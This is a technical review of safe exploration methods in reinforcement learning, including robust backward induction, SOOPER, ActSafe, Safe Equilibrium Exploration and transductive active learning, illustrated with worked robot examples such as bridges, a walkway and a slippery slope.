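Backward induction relies on rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose a distribution for each state and action separately. Badings and colleagues report that with rectangular and convex sets, an agent can compute worst-case policies for simple goals in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. If the adversary's choice in one state restricted its choices in others, the agent could not solve each state separately and would have to track all the restrictions at once.

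Independence can only add models to the set, so it never makes a certificate invalid, but it can make the agent refuse policies that are safe under every model anyone considers plausible. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges in a steady wind of unknown direction. A west wind gives it a 4% chance of slipping on the first bridge and none on the second, and an east wind does the reverse. Either way, the risk of the trip is 4%, which is within the budget. A rectangular set also contains a model in which the wind blows from the west on the first bridge and from the east on the second. Under that model the risk is 7.84%, which exceeds the budget, so the robot refuses the trip.

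On the original walkway, by contrast, the worst case for both morning and evening crossings would be 4.5% whether the robot kept a separate range for each or used one shared $p$. Treating the ranges as independent raises the worst case when the condition that is worst in one state is harmless in another.

The adversary can also change its choice over time. This doesn't raise the risk in the wobbling example, because "fallen" is always the worst next state and "wobbling" the second worst, so the same distribution is worst every second. The 4.25% is therefore the exact risk under one fixed plausible model. In other problems, the ranking of next states can change with the time left. Suppose an action leads either to a rough patch, where the robot has a single 3% chance of falling, or to a smooth ledge, where it has a 1% chance of falling in every remaining second. The rough patch is worse with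 one second left, but the ledge is worse with five, when its total risk is 4.9%. If the data leave the split between the two uncertain, backward induction shifts probability towards the ledge early in a run and towards the rough patch late in it, although the real split never changes. The computed risk can then be higher than the risk under any fixed plausible model. This gap disappears for a fixed policy when runs have no set end and later costs are discounted, because the worst distribution in each state then doesn't depend on the time.

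In return, the certificate from backward induction covers an environment that changes over time. If frost melts during the day, the slip probability drifts, and a certificate for one constant $p$ no longer applies. The backward induction certificate still holds as long as every probability stays within its interval. Whether that's worth the lost policies depends on how much the designer trusts the environment to stay the same.

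An agent can also avoid the combinations by working with a finite list of complete models. Badings and colleagues call such a list a multiple-environment Markov decision process. For the two bridges, the list has two models, one with a west wind and one with an east wind. The robot evaluates its policy under each and takes the higher cost, which gives the correct 4%. It is hard to find a list that is short enough to check and still contains the true model or one close to it.

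### A penalty on uncertainty and a policy to fall back on

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can't work backward through them one by one. Its plausible models are all those within a band around the mean model $\mu_n$, and searching that band for the worst one is intractable. Wendl and colleagues avoid the search with SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm that plans with only the mean model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain.

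SOOPER starts from a prior policy $\hat\pi$, which is safe under every model that the initial knowledge allows. During a run, a second, learned policy proposes each action. Before the agent takes the action, it estimates what would happen if it did so and then handed control to $\hat\pi$ for the rest of the run:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\| \Big)\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a .$$

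The expectation is taken under the mean model. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight, and $\|\sigma_n\|$ combines the uncertainties of all the state coordinates into one number. The agent takes the proposed action at time $t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost it has already run up. Otherwise it switches to $\hat\pi$ and stays with it until the run ends.

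Ignoring discounting, suppose the agent has used 2 of a budget of 5, leaving 3. It goes ahead with a proposed action if it estimates that the action followed by the prior policy would cost 2.5, but hands over to the prior policy if the estimate is 3.2. Since it only goes ahead when a later handover would still fit in the budget, it always has a safe fallback. Wendl and colleagues use this argument to prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee covers the learned policy together with the switch, so the learned policy itself never has to pass the pessimistic test.

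The proof requires $\lambda$ to be large enough for $Q_n$ to exceed the cost under the worst model in the band. The value they derive is

$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{q})\,\beta}{\sigma_w} .$$

Here $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the bound on the kernel, $q$ is the number of state coordinates, and $\beta$ is the width multiplier of the band at the last episode. An error in the predicted next state may lead the agent to high-cost states for the rest of the run, so the formula multiplies the possible error by the maximum cost of the remaining steps. It divides by the noise level $\sigma_w$ because noise makes the predicted and true next states harder to distinguish.

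This bound is very cautious. Take $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four coordinates, $\beta = 6.5$ and a noise variance of 0.25. Then $\lambda$ is about 3,900, and the penalty for a single step exceeds the largest real cost of that step unless $\|\sigma_n\|$ is below 0.00026. An agent that learned only by repeating the same input would need about 15 million observations to reach that threshold, even with $\beta$ held fixed. An agent that applied the formula literally would hand control to the prior policy almost immediately and for a very long time.

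The practical version takes $\sigma_n$ from an ensemble of neural networks and can use a much smaller $\lambda$. To train the learned policy, SOOPER simulates runs that end wherever the switch would occur, and rewards the agent at that point with a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the switch if it can collect more reward without it. In tests on a simulated cart-pole and race car, the agent relied less on the prior policy as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs remained high.

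The main SOOPER experiments use five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole on a cart and steering around hazards. The agent starts with a prior policy trained in a simulator with the wrong physics, such as the wrong pole length, and continues learning under the correct physics. The experiments compare SOOPER with three methods that start from the same prior policy. SAILR, like SOOPER, hands control to a backup policy, while CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for constrained problems and don't guarantee safety during learning. The experiments use five random seeds, and each cost is an average over 128 runs of the policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On tasks where another method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER's final reward was about as high or higher.

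They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car. A controller adjusts the car's steering 60 times a second to guide it towards a goal behind three tyres, with delays in both the motors and the cameras that track the car. The cost of hitting a tyre increases with the car's speed. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five seeds and kept the average cost within the budget throughout.

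These results support the design more than they support the theorem, because an ensemble has no proven band and the agent used no proven $\lambda$. One test suggests that the design tolerates some wrong assumptions. The theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state, but the simulated agents also stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues disturbed their actions with uniform noise of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

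### A finite sample of complete models

Vignola and colleagues return to the idea of a finite list, which here consists of $M$ functions drawn from the Gaussian process prior. In each episode $n$ the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward under the mean model that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

With enough draws, one is very likely to be within $\zeta$ of the true function. A policy that is safe under every draw is safe under that one too, even though the agent can't tell which one it is. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference between that draw and the true function, so the draws don't need to include the worst model in the band.

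As data arrive, the agent clips each draw, moving the sampled function to the nearest edge of the current band wherever it falls outside. If the band contains the true function, clipping can only bring a draw closer to it. Clipping also keeps the draws inside the initial band, so the starting policy, which is safe across that whole band, passes the test in every episode. Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy the agent runs is within the budget with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This guarantee fails only if none of the draws was close to the true function or if some band missed it, and each of these has a probability of at most $\delta$.

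Apart from the margin, this test is easier to pass than the pessimistic one, because the worst of $M$ draws can't be worse than the worst function in the whole band. As with the two bridges, each draw is a single consistent model of how the robot behaves at all speeds, so an adversary can't pick the worst value at each speed separately. Adding draws never weakens the guarantee, but each one adds a constraint and can exclude more policies.

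The margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\, \frac{\sqrt{q}\; T^2\, C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a run and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step. The square appears because an error can occur at any of $T$ steps and each error can affect the cost of up to $T$ later ones. For a run of 100 steps with four coordinates, a largest cost of 1 and the same noise as before, the margin is $40{,}000\,\zeta$. To give up no more than 1 unit of the budget, the agent needs a draw within 0.000025 of the truth everywhere, and the number of draws required to get one rises steeply as $\zeta$ shrinks. The theory therefore offers a choice between a huge sample and a huge margin.

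The experiments use neither. The first set uses a Gaussian process to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with 30 draws and a margin chosen by trial. The cost is the pendulum's rotation speed in one task and the cart's distance from the centre in the other. Vignola and colleagues compare their method with ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, and with a version that applies the constraint only to the mean model, which is a more elaborate form of the best-estimate rule from the walkway example. Over five seeds, the sampling method stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. The mean-only version exceeded the budget in both tasks.

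For speed, these main runs drew a fresh prediction at every step instead of following one sampled function through the whole run. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut. A separate comparison included the method the proof describes, again with 30 draws, and the agent using it committed no violations on either task. A variant that redrew its functions from the updated belief before each episode went slightly over the budget on the cart-pole task.

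The second set of experiments uses ensembles of five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues trained each agent on recorded data and then continued training it live, with 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Requiring safety under all five networks kept the cost within the budget. Using only the average of the networks' cost predictions earned similar rewards but didn't reliably keep to the budget. In the one task where they varied the ensemble's size, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

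They used the same kind of car as Wendl and colleagues, also at 60 Hz. Because of the delays, the controller needs a short history of measurements and commands, and each input to the networks has 45 numbers. The agent first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but slow policy, then drove for 75 episodes. The cost is the energy the car loses in collisions, and the budget of 15 allows light contact with the tyres but penalises heavy collisions. Over three seeds, the sampling method earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the budget on average, while the mean-only version had higher costs during training. Three seeds are few, and the average can be within budget even if one run exceeds it. Still, together with the simulations, the result makes it hard to argue that a good average model is enough.

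### Is the worst case too cautious?

Rigter gives the standard complaint about worst-case methods, that they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in one very unlikely case. The pessimistic test rejects a policy that is unsafe under any plausible model, whether that model is the best estimate or one the data barely failed to rule out. The alternative is to weight models by their probability, for example by averaging over a belief, but this has its own problems.

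The walkway robot's caution halves the reward it could earn, because it crosses once a day when twice would be safe. Rigter also presents the case for accepting such a loss. Passengers and regulators are unlikely to find it reassuring that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes, and might prefer a slower or less versatile car designed to avoid catastrophe even in unlikely situations.

Vignola and colleagues accept the pessimistic test but argue that earlier algorithms, including ActSafe and SOOPER, tighten the constraint more than necessary. Their own simulations partly support this, since their method earned more reward than SOOPER on the five tasks with neural networks while staying within the budget. Several researchers worked on both SOOPER and the new method, so the objection comes largely from a group revising its own work.

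Wendl and colleagues had already tested how much the caution reduces performance. On the cart-pole task, as they raised the weight $\lambda$ step by step, the agent kept to the budget more reliably and earned slightly less reward. In another task, they started SOOPER from three prior policies of different caution, and all three agents reached about the same final performance. So excess caution may mostly delay good performance rather than prevent it, but each result comes from a single simulated task, with weights far below the one in the proof.

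Judging by the formulas, the sampling method hasn't solved the problem in theory either, since its proven margin is as impractical as SOOPER's proven penalty. Both methods work in practice because their designers replace the proven constants with smaller ones and then check the costs. This is reasonable engineering, but it means that nobody has yet demonstrated either theorem's certificate on a real robot.

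Some of the caution comes from loose bounds, and tighter bounds can remove it. After 200 crossings on the rig, the robot can certify one crossing a day with the exact bound but none with the looser L1 bound. The rest of the caution comes from limited data. To certify two crossings a day, the robot would need more data to bring the upper end of its range down to 2.5%.

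## How does learning enlarge the certified set, and where does it stop?

Suppose the rig breaks after the robot's first 200 crossings, and the robot must continue learning on the real walkway, where it may cross only once a day. If it keeps slipping on 2% of crossings, it needs roughly 2,500 crossings in total before it can certify a second daily crossing. The remaining 2,300 would take more than six years.

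Safe exploration repeats a basic loop. The agent runs a certified policy, uses the data to rule out some plausible models, and tests every policy again against the remaining models. The certified set then grows or stays the same. A larger set lets the agent run more policies and collect data it could not collect before.

On the walkway, the loop eventually certifies both truly safe policies because the risk of every policy depends on the same number, $p$. The robot can therefore learn the risk of crossing twice a day by crossing once a day. In most environments, different policies lead to different states, so the loop can stop while some safe policies are still uncertified.

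### A place to start and a way to extrapolate

A robot with no prior knowledge cannot certify even its first action as safe. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) therefore assumes that the robot is given a starting set of safe states and knows how to move between any two of them. Another state counts as safe if the robot can get back from it to the starting set.

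A starting set supplies the first data, but the certified set won't grow unless those data also contain information about what lies outside it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves a version of this. Once an agent has certified everything it can with its present model, it can certify more only by ruling out some possible outcome of an action outside the certified region. But all its data come from inside that region, and no amount of such data would help if the environment could behave in any way outside it.

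The usual remedy is to assume continuity: similar actions in similar states have similar results. If $f(x,u)$ is the next state after action $u$ in state $x$, and $d$ measures distance, Lipschitz continuity requires

$$d\big(f(x_1,u_1),\, f(x_2,u_2)\big) \;\le\; L\; d\big((x_1,u_1),(x_2,u_2)\big)$$

for every two pairs of state and action. The constant $L$ limits how fast the result can change. Each observation then confines the result of an untried action to a ball around the observed next state, and the ball is larger the more the two situations differ. With several observations, the result must lie where all the balls overlap.

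To explore safely, an agent needs an assumption that connects what it has tried to what it hasn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that this requires some form of continuity, but the walkway example suggests that their conclusion is slightly too strong, since a shared unknown number can also provide the connection. For instance, if engineers know a pendulum's equation of motion but not its mass, one good measurement near the bottom of the swing lets them predict how it will behave at the top.

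### Safe Equilibrium Exploration

Yang and colleagues ask how far the loop can enlarge the certified set in an environment without noise, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent must never enter a forbidden state, with no budget for violations.

For each state and action, the agent keeps a *transition set* $\hat f(x,u)$, which contains every next state it still considers possible. A *feasible zone* $Z$ is a collection of state-action pairs that meets two conditions. All its states are permitted, and every possible result of every pair in it is again a state in the zone:

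$$\hat f(x,u) \subseteq \operatorname{states}(Z) \quad \text{for every } (x,u) \in Z .$$

An agent inside the zone therefore always has a next action that keeps it inside. If the transition sets contain the true results, any policy that uses only pairs from the zone is safe forever.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current transition sets and trying every state-action pair in that zone to shrink the transition sets as far as the data allow. Because there is no noise, trying a pair once shrinks its transition set to the single observed result. Outside the zone, SEE discards a possible result if no function with Lipschitz constant $L$ could produce it and also fit the other transition sets. They call the resulting transition sets the *least uncertain model*.

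### A slope with seven safe squares

A small invented example shows how the two steps work and why they can stop early. A robot stands on a slippery slope, divided into a row of squares from 0 at the top to 6 at the bottom. Square 7 and everything after it lie over an edge. The only action is to climb, which may move the robot up, leave it where it is, or end in a slide downhill. These are the true results:

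| Starting square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The robot never goes over the edge from any of the seven squares, so all of them are truly safe. Its owner can set it down on any certified square, but it then has to keep climbing. (Yang and colleagues likewise let a run begin in any state but do not let the agent escape trouble by breaking it off.)

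At first, the robot knows only two transitions, from squares 0 and 1, which both lead to 0. It also knows that moving the starting square by one moves the landing square by at most two, so $L = 2$. From square 2 it can therefore land no farther than square 2, so it can certify that square. From square 3 it might land on 4, then on 6, and then go over the edge, so it can't certify square 3 yet.

| What the robot has just learned | Lowest possible landing from 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 | Certified squares |
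|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 lead to 0 | 4 | 6 | over | over | 0–2 |
| 2 leads to 1 | 3 | 5 | over | over | 0–3 |
| 3 leads to 2 | 2 (known) | 4 | 6 | over | 0–4 |
| 4 leads to 4 | 2 (known) | 4 (known) | 6 | over | 0–4 |

In the last round, the robot learns something new about square 4, but the limits for squares 5 and 6 do not change. It has now tried everything it is allowed to try, and it has certified five of the seven safe squares.

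A cleverer algorithm could not safely get any further. A second slope could be identical up to square 4, but with square 5 leading to 6 and square 6 leading over the edge to 8. This slope also respects $L = 2$, and the robot would have seen the same results on it. Any algorithm that tries square 5 on the safe slope would therefore try it on the dangerous one too, even though there is no noise and the robot knows squares 0 to 4 perfectly.

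The certified set depends heavily on $L$. If the robot cautiously assumed $L = 3$, it could not certify even square 2, because it might slide from 2 to 3, then to 6, then over the edge. If it wrongly assumed $L = 1$, it would certify all seven squares at once. All seven are in fact safe on the first slope, but on the second the robot would go over the edge from square 5.

### Growth and equilibrium

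Yang and colleagues prove that the zone found by SEE never shrinks. A feasible zone stays feasible when possible results are removed from the transition sets, so the new largest zone must contain the old one. With finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds at an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest possible under the model and the model is the least uncertain possible given data from the zone. They note that this zone may be smaller than the largest zone under the true model, as on the slope.

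To find the largest zone, SEE computes how soon things could go wrong. Let $c(x)$ be 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm solves

$$G(x,u) = c(x) + \big(1-c(x)\big)\,\gamma \max_{x' \in \hat f(x,u)} \; \min_{u'} \; G(x',u') .$$

As in robust backward induction, an adversary picks the worst possible next state and the agent picks the best reply. If disaster could come in $N$ steps at the earliest, even when the agent acts as well as it can, $G$ equals $\gamma^N$. In the first round on the slope, $G$ is $\gamma^3$ for square 3, because the agent might move from there to 4, then to 6, then over the edge. The feasible zone is the set of pairs for which $G$ is zero.

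Shrinking the transition sets is harder. Yang and colleagues show that deciding exactly which results to discard is at least as hard as the clique problem, which has no known fast algorithm. They use a faster test that compares transition sets two at a time. This test may keep results that an exact test would discard, so the zone remains safe but may be smaller than necessary.

The experiments tested SEE on three simulated tasks: a point whose acceleration the agent controls, a pendulum, and a unicycle that must avoid an obstacle. SEE never broke a constraint, but the share of the truly feasible zone it reached varied widely.

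| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of the true zone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Point, true constant $L = 1.73$ | 8 | 100% |
| Point, $L = 1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| Point, $L = 2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| Point, starting with one known state and action | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, standard settings | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, larger known region at the start | 7 | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

Raising $L$ from 1.90 to 2.00 reduced the point's zone from everything to almost nothing, much as $L = 3$ does on the slope. This is a problem in practice because designers rarely know the true constant, and to be safe they must guess high. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it gradually, but never below the true value, which the designer would have to estimate some other way.

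The experiment does not show why SEE fell short on the pendulum. The equilibrium itself may cover only about half of the true zone, or the quicker test may have stopped SEE before it reached the equilibrium. All three tasks are also small, and they are favourable because Yang and colleagues built the initial transition sets around the true next states, which guaranteed that the sets were well-calibrated.

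### Which certified action to try

SEE tries everything in its zone in every round, which a real robot seldom has time to do. A shortcut is to try whatever should give the largest immediate increase in the safe set, and Bıyık and colleagues tested that rule in simulation. One of their robots jumps along a hilly line and can return safely from anywhere between −6.6 and 6.6. Using the rule, it reached about −6.2 on one side and stayed near the boundary, trying to extend the safe set a little further. On the other side it never certified anything beyond 1.7, even in a run of 2,000 actions.

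A different rule certified more of the line. It picks the action that should remove the most uncertainty per step needed to reach and try it, counting uncertainty about the results of *all* actions in all states. But none of the rules compared, including this one, covered the whole safe range within 600 actions.

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, also explores by uncertainty, but it works with policies, continuous states and noisy results. It starts from a set $\mathcal{S}_0$ of policies known to be safe and adds policies that are close enough to ones it already has:

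$$\mathcal{S}_n = \mathcal{S}_{n-1} \cup \big\{ \pi : P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d \ \text{ for some } \pi' \in \mathcal{S}_{n-1} \big\} .$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the cost of $\pi'$ under the worst plausible model, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on how much the cost of $\pi$ could exceed that of $\pi'$. This bound depends on how much the two policies' actions differ, on Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics, and on the noise level. If the budget is 5 and $\pi'$ has a worst-case cost of 3, ActSafe can add any policy $\pi$ with $D(\pi,\pi') \le 2$ to the certified set. If more data lower the worst-case cost to 2.5, it can add any policy with $D(\pi,\pi') \le 2.5$.

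To lower the worst cases, ActSafe spends its first episodes running the certified policy that should pass through the most uncertain states:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n} \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\| \sigma_{n-1}(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \big\| \right] .$$

The expectation uses the plausible model $f$ that gives the most uncertain run, so the agent is optimistic about what it might learn and pessimistic about safety. It pursues the reward only after this phase. An agent that pursued reward from the start, As and colleagues argue, would have no reason to run policies near the edge of the certified set. It might never certify the policy with the highest reward if that policy lay outside the starting set.

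### What ActSafe guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs is within the budget. They also prove that it finds a good policy, though only among those it can reach. To define this group, they imagine an agent that knows the true costs. It begins with $\mathcal{S}_0$, adds every policy $\pi$ with

$$J_c(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d - \epsilon$$

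for some $\pi'$ it already has, and repeats this $H$ times. The result is the *reachable safe set*. After enough episodes, ActSafe can name a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in this set. The theorem does not compare it with the best truly safe policy, which may lie outside.

The required number of episodes is very large. It grows with the sixth power of the run length $T$, so doubling the run length multiplies it by at least 64. For runs of 100 steps, $T^6$ alone is a trillion. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the requirement by at least four. The theorem shows that the loop eventually succeeds, but it doesn't help a designer estimate how long to wait.

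The definition of $\mathcal{S}_n$ is also hard to evaluate when states and actions are continuous. The practical version of ActSafe therefore drops the distance $D$ and applies the ordinary pessimistic test to every policy. The ActSafe paper describes the resulting set as a conservative subset of $\mathcal{S}_n$. That does not follow from the paper's definitions, because a policy can pass the pessimistic test without being close to any policy already in $\mathcal{S}_n$. The simpler set is still safe, since it contains only certified policies.

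### ActSafe in experiments

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes to model two simulated systems, a pendulum that must not turn too fast and a pole on a cart that must stay near the centre. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright, a task it had not practised.

ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version that planned with the mean model alone, without pessimism, did incur costs, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that uses uncertainty to guide exploration but has no safety constraint. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the other two. For each plan, it simulated a number of random runs instead of searching for the exact worst model. It then took the run with the highest cost and subtracted a large penalty if that run exceeded the budget.

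ActSafe was then tested on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The agent sees only camera images, and an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. ActSafe broke the constraint far less than three earlier methods. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm from the same group, but violated the constraint much less.

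These results apply only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes), during which the agent collects data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues explain that a network with random initial weights has no basis for choosing safely. They compare the warm-up to practice in a controlled or supervised setting and note that it makes up less than 5% of the data. Both points are reasonable, but the warm-up replaces the starting policy that the theorem assumes. On a real robot without a rig like the walkway's, most of the damage would happen during those 200 episodes.

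Another test replaced the warm-up with a simulator. The agent practised there for 300,000 steps, then continued in an environment with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without pessimism and the constraint-handling optimiser that As and colleagues chose, the agent did not always stay safe after the switch.

Exploring by uncertainty helped most in tasks where reward is rare. On versions of the Safety Gym tasks with few hints about where the goal is, ActSafe did much better than an agent that only followed the reward. On a difficult cart-pole task, OPAX had not learned enough after a million steps of exploration but succeeded with 1.25 million. ActSafe succeeded with a million, which As et al. attribute to the constraint keeping it in a smaller region that it could cover sooner. This advantage may not hold for other tasks, because it requires the rewarding states to lie within the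 region the constraint allows.

### Safe policies cut off from the start

The loop can stop because unsafe policies separate the certified ones from other safe ones. Imagine a robot that chooses how fast to cross a footbridge. Its expected cost is 2 at a slow speed, 3 at a fast speed, and 7 at a medium speed, where its steps match the bridge's natural sway. With a budget of 5, the slow and fast crossings are both truly safe. Under ActSafe's definition, an agent that starts with the slow crossing can add policies up to a distance of 3 from it, the unused part of the budget. If the fast crossing is further away, the agent would have to reach it through the speeds in between, and it can never certify those around medium.

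The same can happen with states. Yang and colleagues note that the largest feasible zone may have several separate regions, and that exploration normally spreads outwards from the boundary of the region where it began. To explore another region, the agent would have to start again inside it.

Whether the separation is permanent depends on the model. If the agent knew the equation for the bridge's sway but not its stiffness and damping, it might measure both while crossing slowly, predict that a fast crossing is safe and certify it directly. The pessimistic test allows such a jump, but ActSafe's original definition does not. If the agent can assume only continuity, its predictions usually become too uncertain for certification long before they reach policies on the other side of the separation.

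### What data from inside cannot settle

Even with no unsafe policies in the way, data from the certified set may leave too much uncertainty about what lies just outside. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, put a number on this. Let $S$ be the set of inputs the agent may try, and $x$ an input it wants to know about. The *irreducible uncertainty* at $x$ is the variance that would remain if the agent knew $f$ exactly everywhere in $S$:

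$$\eta_S^2(x) = \operatorname{Var}\big[f(x) \mid f \text{ on } S\big] .$$

It is zero inside $S$ and usually above zero outside. Under assumptions about the kernel and the way the agent picks its data, Hübotter and colleagues prove that after $n$ observations

$$\sigma_n^2(x) \;\le\; \eta_S^2(x) + C\,\frac{\gamma_{A,S}(n)}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma_{A,S}(n)$ is the most information that $n$ observations in $S$ can give about a target set $A$ containing $x$. For common kernels the second term shrinks towards zero, and the first stays.

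In the earlier braking example, one observation lowered the variance at a nearby speed from 1 to 0.49. If the robot can try only the original speed, ten observations lower the variance at the nearby speed to 0.38 and a hundred lower it to 0.36, but more observations won't lower it further. At the original speed, a hundred observations lower the variance to 0.0025. However often the robot brakes at the original speed, the band around its prediction for the nearby speed extends at least $0.6\beta$ metres either way, where $\beta$ is the width multiplier. The robot can certify the nearby speed only if the predicted slide leaves at least that much room to spare.

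The remaining uncertainty comes from missing data, since a few observations at the nearby speed would remove most of it. It is "irreducible" only in the sense that observations inside $S$ cannot remove it.

How uncertain the agent remains outside the region it has tried depends on how smooth the designer assumes $f$ to be. Suppose a robot knows exactly how it brakes at every speed up to 2 metres per second, and the designer uses a Laplace kernel, which allows rough functions, with a length scale of 1 metre per second. At 2.1 metres per second, 18% of the prior variance remains, and at 2.5 metres per second, 63%. A kernel for smoother functions generally leaves less variance, but if the true function is rougher than the kernel allows, the agent will be overconfident outside the region it has tried.

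The certified set can still grow in small steps, because each newly certified input joins $S$ and lowers the uncertainty a little further out. Growth stops when the uncertainty at every input outside $S$ is too large for that input's safety margin. Hübotter and colleagues apply their method to safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an agent tunes the settings of a system, such as a drone's controller, without ever trying an unsafe one. They prove that the method finds nearly the best setting in the largest reachable safe set. They describe this set as the largest that any safe learning algorithm could explore, which is true under the assumptions about $f$ and the starting set.

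Their method can speed up exploration by picking the safe observation that reveals the most about settings that might turn out to be the best, including ones it has not yet certified, instead of reducing uncertainty everywhere. On two artificial problems and a simulated quadcopter, it did as well as or better than earlier methods and broke no constraints. Choosing better observations brings the agent to the boundary sooner, but moving the boundary takes a better starting point, a stronger assumption that is also true, or data from outside the certified set. On the slope, one climb from square 5 with a safety rope attached would be enough to move it. The robot would land on square 4, conclude that it can slide no lower than 6 from square 6, and certify both remaining squares.

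## Why does noise keep the remaining information above zero?

The robot on the slope needed to climb only once from each certified square, because climbing from a given square always had the same result. On a real slope the results would vary. If the robot climbed from square 4 and landed on square 4, it wouldn't know whether that was typical, and it could always learn a little more by climbing again.

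Whether noise leaves a fixed amount of ignorance that no data can remove depends on what one measures: the agent's uncertainty about the average outcome, the amount it can expect to learn from one more visit, or the unpredictability of the next outcome.

### One speed, tried again and again

Take the braking robot again, and suppose it keeps braking from the same speed. The average slide at that speed is an unknown number. The robot's prior belief about it is a normal distribution with standard deviation $s_0$, and each actual slide differs from the average by normal noise with standard deviation $s$. Each observation adds $1/s^2$ to the inverse of the variance, so after $n$ visits the variance $v_n$ of the robot's belief about the average satisfies

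$$\frac{1}{v_n} = \frac{1}{s_0^2} + \frac{n}{s^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_n = \frac{s_0^2\, s^2}{s^2 + n s_0^2} .$$

This is above zero for every finite $n$. As $n$ grows it approaches $s^2/n$, which tends to zero.

The information gain from the next visit is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A normal distribution with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$, and the next visit adds another $1/s^2$ to $1/v_n$. The gain is therefore

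$$g_n = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{v_n}{v_{n+1}} = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v_n}{s^2}\right),$$

which is also positive for every finite $n$ and also tends to zero.

The next slide itself has variance $v_n + s^2$, since the robot is unsure of the average and the slide will differ from the average anyway. More data bring this variance down towards $s^2$ but never below it. With $s_0 = 1$ metre and $s = 0.5$ metres, the numbers are:

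| Visits so far | Variance of the average slide | Gain from the next visit | Variance of the next slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.805 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.294 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.2525 |

After 100 visits the robot typically knows the average slide to within about 5 centimetres, but it still mispredicts a single slide by about half a metre. So noise keeps the remaining information above zero after any finite number of visits, although that information approaches zero as the visits accumulate. The unpredictability of the next slide does not approach zero, because noise sets a minimum that the robot cannot reduce by learning.

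Without noise, the robot would learn the average slide exactly from one visit, so $v_1$ would be zero and later visits would add no information. With even a tiny amount of noise, later visits still add some. If the noise were only 5 centimetres, the information gain from the eleventh visit would be 0.048, slightly more than in the table. After ten visits, though, the robot would know the average slide to within 1.6 centimetres instead of 16. To judge whether the belief is already narrow enough to keep the robot away from a wall, a designer needs $v_n$, because information gain measures only how much the belief narrows relative to its present width.

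### Exploration has to stop at a threshold

To bring the standard deviation of the average down to a tolerance $e$, the robot needs

$$n \ge \frac{s^2}{e^2} - \frac{s^2}{s_0^2}$$

visits. With the numbers above, that is 25 visits for 10 centimetres, 100 for 5 centimetres and 2,500 for 1 centimetre. No number of visits is enough for a tolerance of zero. An agent that refused to stop while it could still learn something would explore forever, so the designer has to set a threshold.

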